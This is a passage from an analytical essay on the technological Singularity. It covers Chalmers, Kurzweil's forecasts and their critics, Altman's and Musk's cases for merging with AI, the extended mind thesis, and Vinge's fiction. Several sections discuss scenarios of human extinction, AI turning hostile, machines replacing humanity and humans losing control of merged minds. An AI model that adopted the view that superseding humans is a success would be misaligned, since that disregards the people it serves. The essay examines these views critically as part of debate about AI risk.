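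His main reply is that the argument does not require general intelligence. It requires a capacity, which he calls $G$, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still, in at least the same proportion. It also requires a capacity, $H$, that people care about and that rises when $G$ rises far enough. $G$ might be programming ability and $H$ some kind of reasoning. Suppose human programmers score 100 and can create a system that scores 110. If proportionality holds for programming, that system can create one that scores at least 121, and the first column of the table follows without any mention of intelligence. Reasoning improves along with programming if the two are linked.

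This version resembles the argument people now make about AI research. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a widespread view that AI systems will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, and that the resulting feedback loop will produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The claim about automation concerns $G$, but virtually every cognitive task covers many different $H$s, each of which needs its own link to $G$.

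Chalmers admits these links are uncertain. He finds an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy. A weaker link would be enough, since better designers might be able to create systems that excel at $H$ without excelling at it themselves.

The reply answers the objection that intelligence is many things, because the argument now needs only one of them to amplify itself. It does not fully answer Brock's objection, because people must still be able to compare amounts of $G$ as ratios. That is easier for a narrow skill, which can be measured by problems solved or time taken, than for intelligence as a whole. The reply also does not provide the mechanism Pinker asks for, but it does show where to look for one, which is in whether better programming systems produce proportionately better ones.

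### Where people would fit

Good's argument implies nothing about whether people will merge with machines. Its conclusion would hold even if the machines designed one another in isolation and no one ever had a brain implant. Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, but only until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. He thought humanity might then survive indefinitely or become "redundant".

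Chalmers counts a person with sufficiently powerful brain implants as AI+, so enhanced people could start an intelligence explosion. But he suspects that any mind with a biological core would be at best the first stage, because the brain's speed and structure would hold it back.

Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for people, one of which is extinction. Another is isolation, in which people and machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. He compares this to a society that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere. In a third, people would live among the machines as inferiors. The difference in speed might make a shared life unworkable, and human lives might seem much less significant. He thinks this outcome would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

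The remaining option is integration, either through brain enhancement or through emulation followed by enhancement. It could happen before the explosion, or after it, perhaps because people had designed the machines to want to enhance humans. Chalmers expects that people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to keep up in the long run, which raises the question of whether they would survive the change. He prefers integration because he judges it the best outcome for people, but somebody would still have to develop the technology and choose to use it.

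## Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating progress and merger

Chalmers hoped for integration with the machines, but Kurzweil predicts it and gives dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected people to merge with their technology before the middle of the century. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he keeps his earlier date of about 2045. Like Good, he expects machines to design better machines, but his forecast starts from a trend he thinks is far older than computers.

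### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Engineers use existing computers to design faster ones. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law*, extends the idea to biology, arguing that evolution produced people, who produced technology and now use it to make better technology. He also expects the growth rate to rise, because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Computing, for example, grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005.

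Kurzweil's main evidence is the price-performance of computing, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. He plots the best machines from 1939 to 2023, and on a logarithmic scale they lie roughly on a straight line. Moore's law covers only the part of this trend that came from shrinking transistors. The trend began before the transistor existed, so he expects it to continue with some other technology when transistors can't shrink any further.

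If computing per dollar doubles every $d$ months, then 20 years multiply it by $2^{240/d}$. The result is very sensitive to $d$:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Kurzweil in 2005) | 20 | 1,048,576-fold |
| 16 months (Kurzweil in 2024) | 15 | 32,768-fold |
| 24 months | 10 | 1,024-fold |

The 2024 figure fits his data. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have given a 262,000-fold gain. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares the same data with the 2005 projection, which allowed for a rising growth rate, and finds that computing per $1,000 in 2023 was about one hundredth of the projected level. Since 1959, Kurzweil's figures imply a doubling about every 19 months. So the exponential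 trend is real and has lasted a long time, but its growth rate has risen only slightly.

Kurzweil makes a second and much looser claim, that the rate of "paradigm shift" doubles every decade. By this he means the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the speed of the year 2000. The number matches a sum in which every decade counts at the speed it reaches by its end:

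$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024) = 20{,}460 \text{ years.}$$

If the speed rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 15,000. Unlike calculations per dollar, a year of progress has no agreed unit, and Hanson's point against Vinge, that economic measures show little acceleration, also applies here. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019, while computing became far cheaper. These figures predate the recent advances in AI, so they do not rule out an acceleration now.

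### The six epochs

Kurzweil places computing in a six-epoch history of the universe. Each epoch uses the information processing of the one before it to create something new.

| Epoch | What holds the information | What develops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Carbon compounds complex enough for life |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Organisms with brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | People who can model the world and act on their plans |
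| 4. Technology | Hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including intelligence |
| 5. Merger | Brains and machines together | A mostly non-biological human intelligence |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | Matter reorganised to compute as well as physics allows |

Progress speeds up from one epoch to the next. The most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, whereas the price-performance of computers doubles in little more than a year. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that people were still in the fourth epoch and that human-level AI would bring them to the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence would spread from Earth at up to the speed of light. It might spread faster if later minds find a way around that limit, though he admits this is highly speculative.

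The first four of Kurzweil's epochs describe the past, and they do not prove that a fifth will follow. The scheme is more useful for understanding why he does not regard merger with machines as a break with human nature. He sees it as the next step in a process that has always built new forms of intelligence out of old ones.

### From human-level AI to merger

Kurzweil's route to 2045 has three stages, and each assumes more than cheap computing.

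Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029, and his test is whether an AI can pass for a person in a demanding text conversation. In 2005 he treated hardware and software as separate requirements. For the hardware, he estimated that simulating all the regions of a brain would take between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ calculations per second, and used the higher figure to be cautious. For the software, he expected better brain scanners to let researchers work out how each region operates. By 2024 he gave more weight to artificial neural networks, which adjust the strengths of their connections as they learn from examples. The forecast assumes that one of these methods produces general ability as well as success at particular tasks.

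Kurzweil forecasts a link between the neocortex and the cloud in the 2030s. In his 2005 account, billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries communicate with neurons. His 2024 account puts the link in the upper levels of the neocortex. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he has in mind a few million to a few tens of millions of channels. At the start of this stage, the non-biological part of a mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

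Several trends besides computing would have to continue for this to work. In one statement of the forecast, Kurzweil puts the rate of miniaturisation at a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. At that rate, a device one millimetre across would take about 31 years to shrink to five thousandths of a millimetre, roughly the width of a capillary. Even then, a nanobot would need power and a way to send signals out of the skull, and it would have to avoid blocking the capillary. Engineers cannot predict when those problems will be solved from the rate of miniaturisation. They would also need to know what the signals of millions of neurons mean, the same difficulty Vinge found with high-capacity links in 1993.

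Kurzweil forecasts a millionfold gain in the mind's capacity by 2045. The biological part of the mind would stay about as it is, while the rest improved along with computers. Growing from a thousand times the brain's capacity to a million times takes ten doublings, or a little over 13 years at one every 16 months. A link that multiplied capacity a thousandfold would therefore have to be working by about 2032, at the start of the decade Kurzweil names.

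Kurzweil's figure for the gain has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase by 2045, while in the 2024 book he writes of "many millions-fold". Both are estimates of computing capacity. To treat them as multiples of intelligence, he has to assume that a mind with a million times the hardware can have correspondingly better thoughts. Chalmers needed a separate premise for a similar step.

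Kurzweil's date of 2045 came from a calculation about hardware. *Halfway to the Singularity* explains that he expected $1,000 to buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second by then. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would therefore add capacity for $10^{35}$ calculations per second each year. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, assuming ten billion people with brains that each perform $10^{16}$ calculations per second. Kurzweil didn't explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

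According to Kurzweil's later data, $1,000 bought only about $10^{14}$ calculations per second in 2023. Reaching $10^{26}$ would take another 40 doublings, which at the 16-month pace would last until about 2076. The 2045 date therefore no longer follows from the price-performance chart, although a Singularity that year remains possible because better software can do more with each calculation.

### Why Kurzweil sees AI as an extension of people

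In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". His first reason is that people make the machines, partly by studying their own brains. His second is that a machine that a person thinks with would be part of that person, much as the neocortex is now.

In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), Kurzweil still argued from AI's human origins. He said AI "did not come from Mars" and described putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are". He defined human beings as creatures that expand how they think, so in his view building AI is a very human thing to do.

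The argument from connection explains Kurzweil's interest in brain-computer interfaces. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that in September he became a product and vision advisor to Subsense, a company whose interface is still limited to laboratory work and tests on mice. At the announcement, Kurzweil said he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain, because an external device slows people's access to AI.

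The machines' human origin is the weaker reason to expect them to be friendly, since people also make weapons and companies that can harm their makers. Connecting machines to human brains would give the two more of a common interest, but Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the link to the neocortex in the 2030s. Very capable machines would therefore exist apart from any human mind for some years, and the law of accelerating returns doesn't imply that they would be friendly in the meantime. Kurzweil accepts that the new technologies could threaten human survival, but he thinks people can manage the danger.

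Some people would refuse the link. Kurzweil expects the enhanced minds, out of respect for their biological heritage, to use a small part of their capacity to serve these people. Molly, a character in his 2005 book and an ordinary woman of 2004, objects. When she hears that a being from 2048 feels reverence for people like her, she answers that she will be its "revered pet". In the dialogue, Kurzweil gives her assurances but no mechanism that would make the enhanced minds keep them. A separate problem is whether people who accepted the link would remain themselves. Kurzweil answers it by identifying a person with a pattern of information.

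### Exponential curves and S-curves

No physical quantity can double forever. The physicist Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, on which the rate of growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left. Its simplest form is the logistic function

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}},$$

where $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the midpoint and $a$ sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint the curve is almost the same as an exponential. When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is already 15% too high, and most people would notice the difference.

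Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was nearing the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. Modis objected that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. If the word meant the point when a trend begins to have serious effects on society, he thought a trend usually got there at 7% to 13% of its ceiling. By that estimate, growth would stop at no more than about 14 times the level of the knee.

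Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, had already agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but he was interested in its consequences. When the early Internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but a doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world. He answered the S-curve objection by saying that any single technology does level off, but another then takes over. Computing moved from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow.

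Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts this, but thinks the larger ceiling is so high that the Singularity comes first. They therefore disagree only about the height of the ceiling, and past data can't settle that. When an S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, an exponential that matches its early growth is only 1% too high, and no real chart of computer prices is accurate enough to reveal that gap. A good exponential fit shows that the ceiling isn't close, but not whether there is room for another hundredfold gain or another trillionfold.

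Modis's estimate for computing was wrong. He expected price-performance to level off within a factor of 14, but it rose 11,200-fold after 2005. Even counting from 2012, when he was writing, doubling every 16 months gives a gain of about 300-fold by 2023. But his general point still applies to the decades ahead. The philosopher Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, criticizes Kurzweil for neglecting the limits that physics and energy supplies could place on growth. She thinks the law has become "a doctrine of faith", with dates based more on conviction than on measurement.

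Kurzweil sometimes invites this criticism by presenting the outcome as inevitable. Yet in 2006 he wrote that nobody should extend an exponential trend without checking that new technologies are available to support it and will not saturate. On that more careful reading, the law is a forecast with conditions that forecasters must recheck for each new kind of chip.

### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's longest charts run from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. They plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, while the Web appeared 14 years after the personal computer.

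The obvious objection is that people chose the milestones, and they tend to list recent events in more detail because they know far more about them. If a historian lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on this kind of chart. A historian in 1500 whose knowledge of the past faded in the same way would have drawn the same line, and it would have seemed to show history accelerating towards 1500.

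Kurzweil replied that the line did not depend on which events he chose. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. This answers a charge that he cherry-picked events, but the bias towards recent events remains, because all the compilers were looking back from about the same date. Some of the acceleration must be real, since no choice of events would make the Stone Age look as inventive as the twentieth century, but the charts cannot show how much.

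Kurzweil's charts also cannot supply a date for the singularity. In an essay on his website, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly discussed an attempt to extend the line, and Kurzweil replied that the extension was "utterly invalid". The charts plot time before the present, so the line cannot continue into the future. Kurzweil said they were meant to show only that change had sped up. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a hyperbola to the same kind of series, and this curve does give a date.

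Modis compiled one of the series, from 28 clusters of events, and later used it to argue against the Singularity. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his earlier work, he reports that an exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. An S-curve predicted the next one in about 2033. But this test also depends on what counts as a milestone. Someone who counted the rise of deep learning could say that the exponential trend had predicted quite well.

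### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves objected in *MIT Technology Review* that even if computing keeps getting cheaper, someone still has to work out what software to run on it. AI Impacts' summary of their case, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Copying a brain would still require understanding it, because a scan of its parts does not show how they behave.

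Allen and Greaves doubted Kurzweil's forecast mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find that the next level of explanation is more complicated, so each advance takes more work than the last. Discoveries about the brain also come irregularly, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign that they were speeding up exponentially. AI Impacts noted that their argument was entirely qualitative. Even slow progress might be enough to reach the singularity by 2045, and nobody could tell without measuring how fast research was moving and how much remained to be done.

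In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and had ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. One of those arguments concerns how much there is to understand about the brain. The genome contains the brain's design, and Kurzweil calculated that the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, because growth repeats the same patterns with random variation.

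This answer is incomplete because the genome's size limits the length of the instructions but doesn't show how hard it is to work out what they do. Cells carry them out through an enormous number of chemical interactions, and the brain then learns from years of experience. Even a short computer program can behave in ways that its author finds very hard to explain.

The complexity brake is now a much weaker objection to human-level AI, because developers found a way to get capable software without understanding the brain first. Kurzweil points out in the 2024 book that researchers had the basic idea of many-layered neural networks in the 1960s but lacked the computing power and data to train them. Between 1969 and 2016 computing became about 2.8 billion times cheaper, and the networks began to solve problems that had defeated hand-written rules. People still had to invent better training methods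 and collect the examples, but cheap computing made up for much of the missing theory. Sarosiek objects that systems such as GPT and Gemini lack common sense, but she relies on studies from 2024 and earlier, which are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

She also argues that faster processing does not create meaning, because a machine handles signs without interpreting them. If she is right, a larger mind might have no richer experience, and merging might not expand consciousness as Kurzweil hopes. The machine might still be just as capable, since a system could design chips or prove theorems without understanding them.

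The complexity brake matters much more for the merger. Developers can train a neural network on text without knowing how a brain stores a memory, but they cannot usefully connect a computer to the neocortex without learning a good deal about what its signals mean. Sarosiek likewise writes that Kurzweil's link to the cloud depends on breakthroughs in neuroscience that are still speculative. Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineers make them. AI could speed up the analysis and suggest better experiments, but researchers would still have to test devices in living brains and wait to see whether they were safe, and cheaper computing does little to shorten that wait.

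## The case for merging with AI to keep up with it

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines because he thinks progress leads there. Others recommend merging as a defence. They argue that if machines are going to surpass people anyway, joining the machines may be the best way to keep some influence over what happens. The best-known advocates are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him and later started the brain-implant company Neuralink.

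### Altman's argument

In *The Merge*, Altman (2017) argues that superhuman AI will come unless people destroy themselves first, and that nobody can stop it because scientists eventually achieve whatever the laws of physics allow. He also argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate. He thinks a merger would avoid this by putting people and machines on one team, whose members care about everyone else's well-being, and calls it "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he writes, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one).

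Altman needs to show only that merging is safer than staying separate, not that it is safe. But the conflict he fears would arise only if machines wanted to dominate, and developers may be able to build machines that don't. Joining two minds also does not guarantee that either will care about the other. In a blog post replying to Altman, Hudson (2017) noted that the plan assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

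### Musk's argument

Musk puts more weight on the speed of communication. He made his fullest case in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, an essay that the blogger Tim Urban published in April 2017 after interviewing him. Musk thought that communicating with a phone by moving two thumbs was so slow that an advanced AI would "just go by itself". He thought the AI would be more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them. With a fast enough link, he argued, the AI would feel like part of the person, as hunger and reasoning do now. People who stayed separate might become something like house cats, and he added that this would be a good outcome.

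Musk also feared that a small group would monopolise AI. He thought that billions of people, each with an AI extension, could keep one another in check, which he called a "democratization of intelligence" in a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*. At a Neuralink event in July 2019, according to Vice, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with an implant they could "go along for the ride". In August 2024, in Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he warned that an AI would get bored waiting for people to speak, because it would be "like talking to a tree".

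Fear of a monopoly on AI is a reason to spread it widely, but people could have their own AI without an implant. Only the argument about speed requires an implant, and it is the weaker argument. Slow communication would make people less useful to an AI, but it is unclear why it would make the AI hostile. Developers do not need to build an AI that gets bored, and a chess program already waits however long its opponent takes to move.

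Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives a better reason for a close connection: people may need one to keep their collective grasp of the world. The essay adds that the alternative, strict limits on AI, would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. On this view, the implant helps people understand what the machines are doing, whether or not the speed of human speech matters to the machines.

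Musk's plan depends on timing, because he did not want superintelligence to get far ahead of the interface. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities would be able to use the interface within eight to ten years, or by 2025 to 2027.

### How their positions have changed

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The philosopher Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, thinks Altman meant to calm people worried about their jobs, and contrasts the statement with Altman's 2017 post. A month later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, rejected "entirely automating everything" as unfulfilling and dangerous. They wrote that AI must remain under human control and that people must decide what is worth doing.

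Augmenting people is compatible with merging, and Altman has also backed Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company. He has changed his view more on what people can control. In 2017 he presented merging as the way to avoid a conflict with machines that people could not otherwise prevent. In 2026 he and Pachocki expected people to keep directing the machines, and they proposed an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. If such an organisation could work, people would have an alternative to merging or being overtaken.

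Musk has moved the other way. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his August 2014 post, in which he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In April 2025 he wrote that people increasingly appeared to be just that. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

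According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers took the October post to mean that machines should replace humanity, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Musk's sentence describes success without mentioning people, but it does not quite commit him to replacing them, since superintelligence could spread to the stars with people still alive.

In a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He put his hope in giving AI the right values. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep people because they are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that the AI might be able to turn people into something more interesting still. Musk has not given up on implants, though. In January 2026, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*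 (Olson, 2026) reported that he planned to increase Neuralink's production so that people could keep pace with AI.

### Whether the merger has already begun

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had begun a few years earlier. He argued that people followed their phones' instructions, that social media feeds determined how they felt, and that people in turn improved the algorithms. He thought a merger could take the form of electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Musk likewise told Fridman that anyone with a phone and a laptop is "already a cyborg". Hudson disagreed that the merge had begun, because he understood it as the point at which human intelligence itself starts to accelerate, and he was fairly sure that had not happened.

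Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark gave a well-known argument that could support the milder claim. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. Inga, whose memory is normal, wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto finds the address in his notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, Otto also believed it before he looked in his notebook.

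This is the extended mind thesis, that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind if they play the right role in that person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers did not think that every useful object qualifies. They pointed to four features of Otto's notebook:

- Otto uses it constantly and rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds there.
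- He consciously accepted the information at some point and wrote it down for that reason.

They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary, since people can acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

A chatbot that stores someone's plans and preferences could meet all four conditions, if the person relied on it as Otto relies on his notebook. Its other answers fit the conditions less well. Someone who asks a chatbot when a distant war ended may never have known the date, in which case the answer doesn't meet the fourth condition. If we dropped that condition, we might have to say that a devoted user already believes everything the chatbot would say if asked. Chatbots also give wrong answers that sound confident, so a careful user checks them. That user therefore fails the third condition and is further from a merger by this test than someone who checks less.

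Clark and Chalmers also thought that reasoning could extend beyond the head, as when someone does long multiplication on paper. Working through a problem with a chatbot might count as reasoning of this kind, even if the chatbot's knowledge does not become the user's. Critics such as the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that depending on a process does not make it part of your mind.

The mild claim is therefore reasonable for some users and some uses. But it gives little support to the strategic argument, because a tool can be part of someone's mind without leaving that person in control. Altman's own examples were algorithms he found very hard to resist. Unlike Otto's notebook, which no advertiser pays to change, social media makes money for the companies that run it by influencing what users look at.

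### Whether a merged person would stay in control

Urban asked Musk whether an interface would make enough difference, given how much faster computers think than people. Musk conceded that it would not solve every problem, but said more bandwidth was "directionally correct". He told Fridman that a link of a million bits a second might be possible in five years. That would still be a million times slower than the trillion bits a second at which he expects AI to communicate.

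The difference in speed could give the AI most of the control even if the person had the final say. If the AI considers a million plans and shows the person three, the person can choose freely among those three, but the AI has already rejected all the others.

Musk's best reply to the claim that the faster or smarter part must be in charge is a comparison with the brain, and it is a good one. He told Fridman that the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, which he associates with basic desires, yet mostly works to satisfy it. An AI could serve the person in the same way, with the human part as the "source of will". But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, whereas engineers would have to give the AI its aims. If they can make it serve people reliably, people may be safe without an implant, and if they can't, the implant gives an unreliable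 machine access to the brain. A defender could answer that a direct link would help the AI learn what its user wants, which might make it easier to make the AI reliable.

Musk pointed out that most sex has no reproductive purpose. People have learned to satisfy a desire that evolved for reproduction without reproducing. An AI devoted to the limbic system could similarly keep people pleased while neglecting what they value on reflection. When Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering, Musk agreed that some do, and that people have higher goals such as understanding the universe. The AI would have to serve these goals too.

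Competition is a harder problem. Suppose an AI takes ten seconds to do a task and its human partner takes another ten to approve the result. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster, the total falls only from 20 seconds to just over 10. A rival using an equally fast AI without human approval finishes in a hundredth of a second. Musk similarly told Patel that companies made up entirely of AI and robots would vastly outperform any with "people in the loop". If he is right, a merged worker would be better off than an ordinary one but would still lose to a machine working alone.

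The best reply is that speed is not all that matters. Altman and Pachocki want people to set the direction and make the trade-offs, and an AI that acts before its user has decided what to do may do the wrong thing faster. A person could also set a goal and let the AI work for days without interruption. This ordinary delegation removes much of the delay without a merger. Where faster decisions bring an advantage, governments would have to require a human role and enforce the rule against companies and countries that gained by breaking it. This might be easier than stopping AI development altogether, but merger seemed necessary because this kind of coordination was lacking, and the rule would still require it.

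A company might also own the link. In Urban's account of Musk's plan, the implant connects the brain to a customised AI in the cloud, so the most capable part of the merged mind would run on somebody else's computers. The owner could raise the price, change the software or shut the system down. Urban also warned that a hacker might alter a person's thoughts or vote without the person noticing. If the extended mind thesis is true, altering the system could mean altering the person. The philosopher Schneider (2019) argues in *The Future of the Mind* that AI companies should not decide the shape of the mind, and compares their ethics boards to a fox guarding a henhouse.

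Musk can reply that he wants to prevent concentrated ownership. Laws could give users the right to inspect the software, switch suppliers and keep an implant working after its maker closes. These protections are possible and would help, but they have to come from law rather than from the implant itself. Musk's argument for checks and balances fails if a few companies can change what billions of supposedly independent minds do.

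### Who could join, and on what terms

Torres asks who will own the computers that run digital minds, and who will have the chance to merge. Torres answers that the technology's owners would never admit the masses, since rich people already separate themselves in gated communities and bunkers. Torres is thinking mainly of uploading, which Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 was the "full-on-crazy version" and something he would love.

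Musk, by contrast, predicts in remarks quoted on organism.earth that "anyone who wants" could have superhuman cognition, because they would earn so much more afterwards. Altman and Pachocki promise everyone on Earth a personal AGI, meaning an AI with general human-level ability. Torres's evidence shows that some rich people like to live apart, but companies also profit by selling to billions of customers, as they do with phones. But if companies without people outperform those with them, as Musk told Patel, an enhanced person may not earn enough to pay for the enhancement.

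The changes that merging requires could also be troubling, as could the pressure to accept them. Torres argues that uploaded people would have no bodies and could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between them would weaken. Torres would classify them as a new species because they would differ so much from biological humans. An implant would change people far less, and Musk said in 2019 that nobody would have to have one. But if people without implants are left behind, as he also predicted, many will feel they have little choice. Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment the children's intelligence. Those children would be connected to a machine before they were old enough to consent.

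## How fiction has told the Singularity and the merger

Novelists wrote about people merging with machines long before Altman or Musk recommended it, and Vinge came to the Singularity through fiction. He told the online magazine Strange Horizons that he first used the word in his own sense on a conference panel in 1982. He had already described such a change in "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in the United States, published in 1966.

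### Writing about minds greater than the writer's

In "Bookworm, Run!", government scientists connect the brain of a chimpanzee named Norman to a computer and mistakenly give him access to the government's main databank. He escapes and uses its contents, including adventure stories, to evade his pursuers. When he gets too far away for the data link to work, he becomes an ordinary animal again. The officials resolve never to try the experiment on a person, because an enhanced person might conquer the world. Then they learn that the Soviet Union plans to enhance one of its leaders, and fear they will have to do the same. Vinge later argued that the same fear of rivals would make bans fail.

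A human author can write about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, but Campbell told Vinge that nobody could write the story of a human whose intelligence had been amplified. In a passage reprinted in *Vinge's Law*, an online reference entry, Vinge concluded from the rejection that writers can keep a superhuman character offstage, or show it as a child, in disguise or after it has gone senile. Otherwise, he wrote, they can only "creep up on the Singularity".

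Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can’t Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, because he had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs before either existed. But a writer can describe a rocket from the outside, whereas writing a superhuman character requires thinking of the decisions that character makes.

Authors do have some advantages over their characters, and *Vinge's Law* lists three that Yudkowsky identified. An author can plant useful objects in earlier chapters, give the character only problems that the character can solve, and decide that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that an author can also spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds. Fiction can therefore portray a faster mind much better than a deeper one. Deciding that the plan works is the trick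 most likely to mislead a forecaster. Many clever-sounding plans fail in real life, so someone who learned about superintelligence from novels might overestimate how reliably its plans would work.

In Vinge's "True Names" (1981), two people briefly become superhuman. The government forces a hacker, Roger Pollack, to hunt a figure called the Mailman through a shared virtual world. Pollack and a fellow hacker, Erythrina, take over computing power around the world to fight him, then give it up because they do not want to be tyrants. The Mailman turns out to be a forgotten security program. It had answered messages only after long delays, which hid that it could not imitate a person in real time. Erythrina is really an old woman becoming senile, and she is moving her personality into the program piece by piece so that it will outlive her body.

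The story's best-documented influence was on ideas about Internet policy, not superintelligence. According to Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), many Internet veterans said it had shaped their views. Within a few years, readers could apply what Vinge wrote about false names and privacy, but nobody could yet try moving a personality into a program.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) never shows the Singularity. Its characters own "bobbles", mirrored spheres inside which time stops. In Kirkus Reviews' summary, humanity vanishes in the twenty-third century, and the people who were inside bobbles try to rebuild a society 50 million years from now. They come from different periods and have different levels of technology, which lets Vinge show how fast technology was changing before humanity vanished. None of them saw it happen. The main plot is a murder mystery. Someone left a woman named Marta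 outside when the others jumped forward in time, and she grew old and died alone. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), thinks Marta's diary of those years is what makes the book worth rereading.

Vinge avoids describing a superhuman mind in this novel, but he still makes the strong assumption that everyone outside the bobbles disappeared, so nobody refused or was left behind. A 1987 review for the Libertarian Futurist Society describes an afterword in which Vinge wonders whether the same change has already happened to beings on other planets, which would explain why we hear nothing from them. That explanation also requires nearly everyone to disappear, since even a few who stayed might keep broadcasting.

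In the 1993 essay, Vinge described "an opaque wall across the future" that science fiction writers had begun to notice. They had once set superhuman civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their own extrapolations put the unknowable close to the present. Vinge's later novels avoid this problem with an invented law of nature that lowers the limit on intelligence towards the centre of the galaxy, so ordinary people can still have adventures there. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) said many writers of technically careful science fiction felt they had to address the Singularity, "if only to explain why they can keep it at least partially offstage".

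### "Blood Music" and merger without consent

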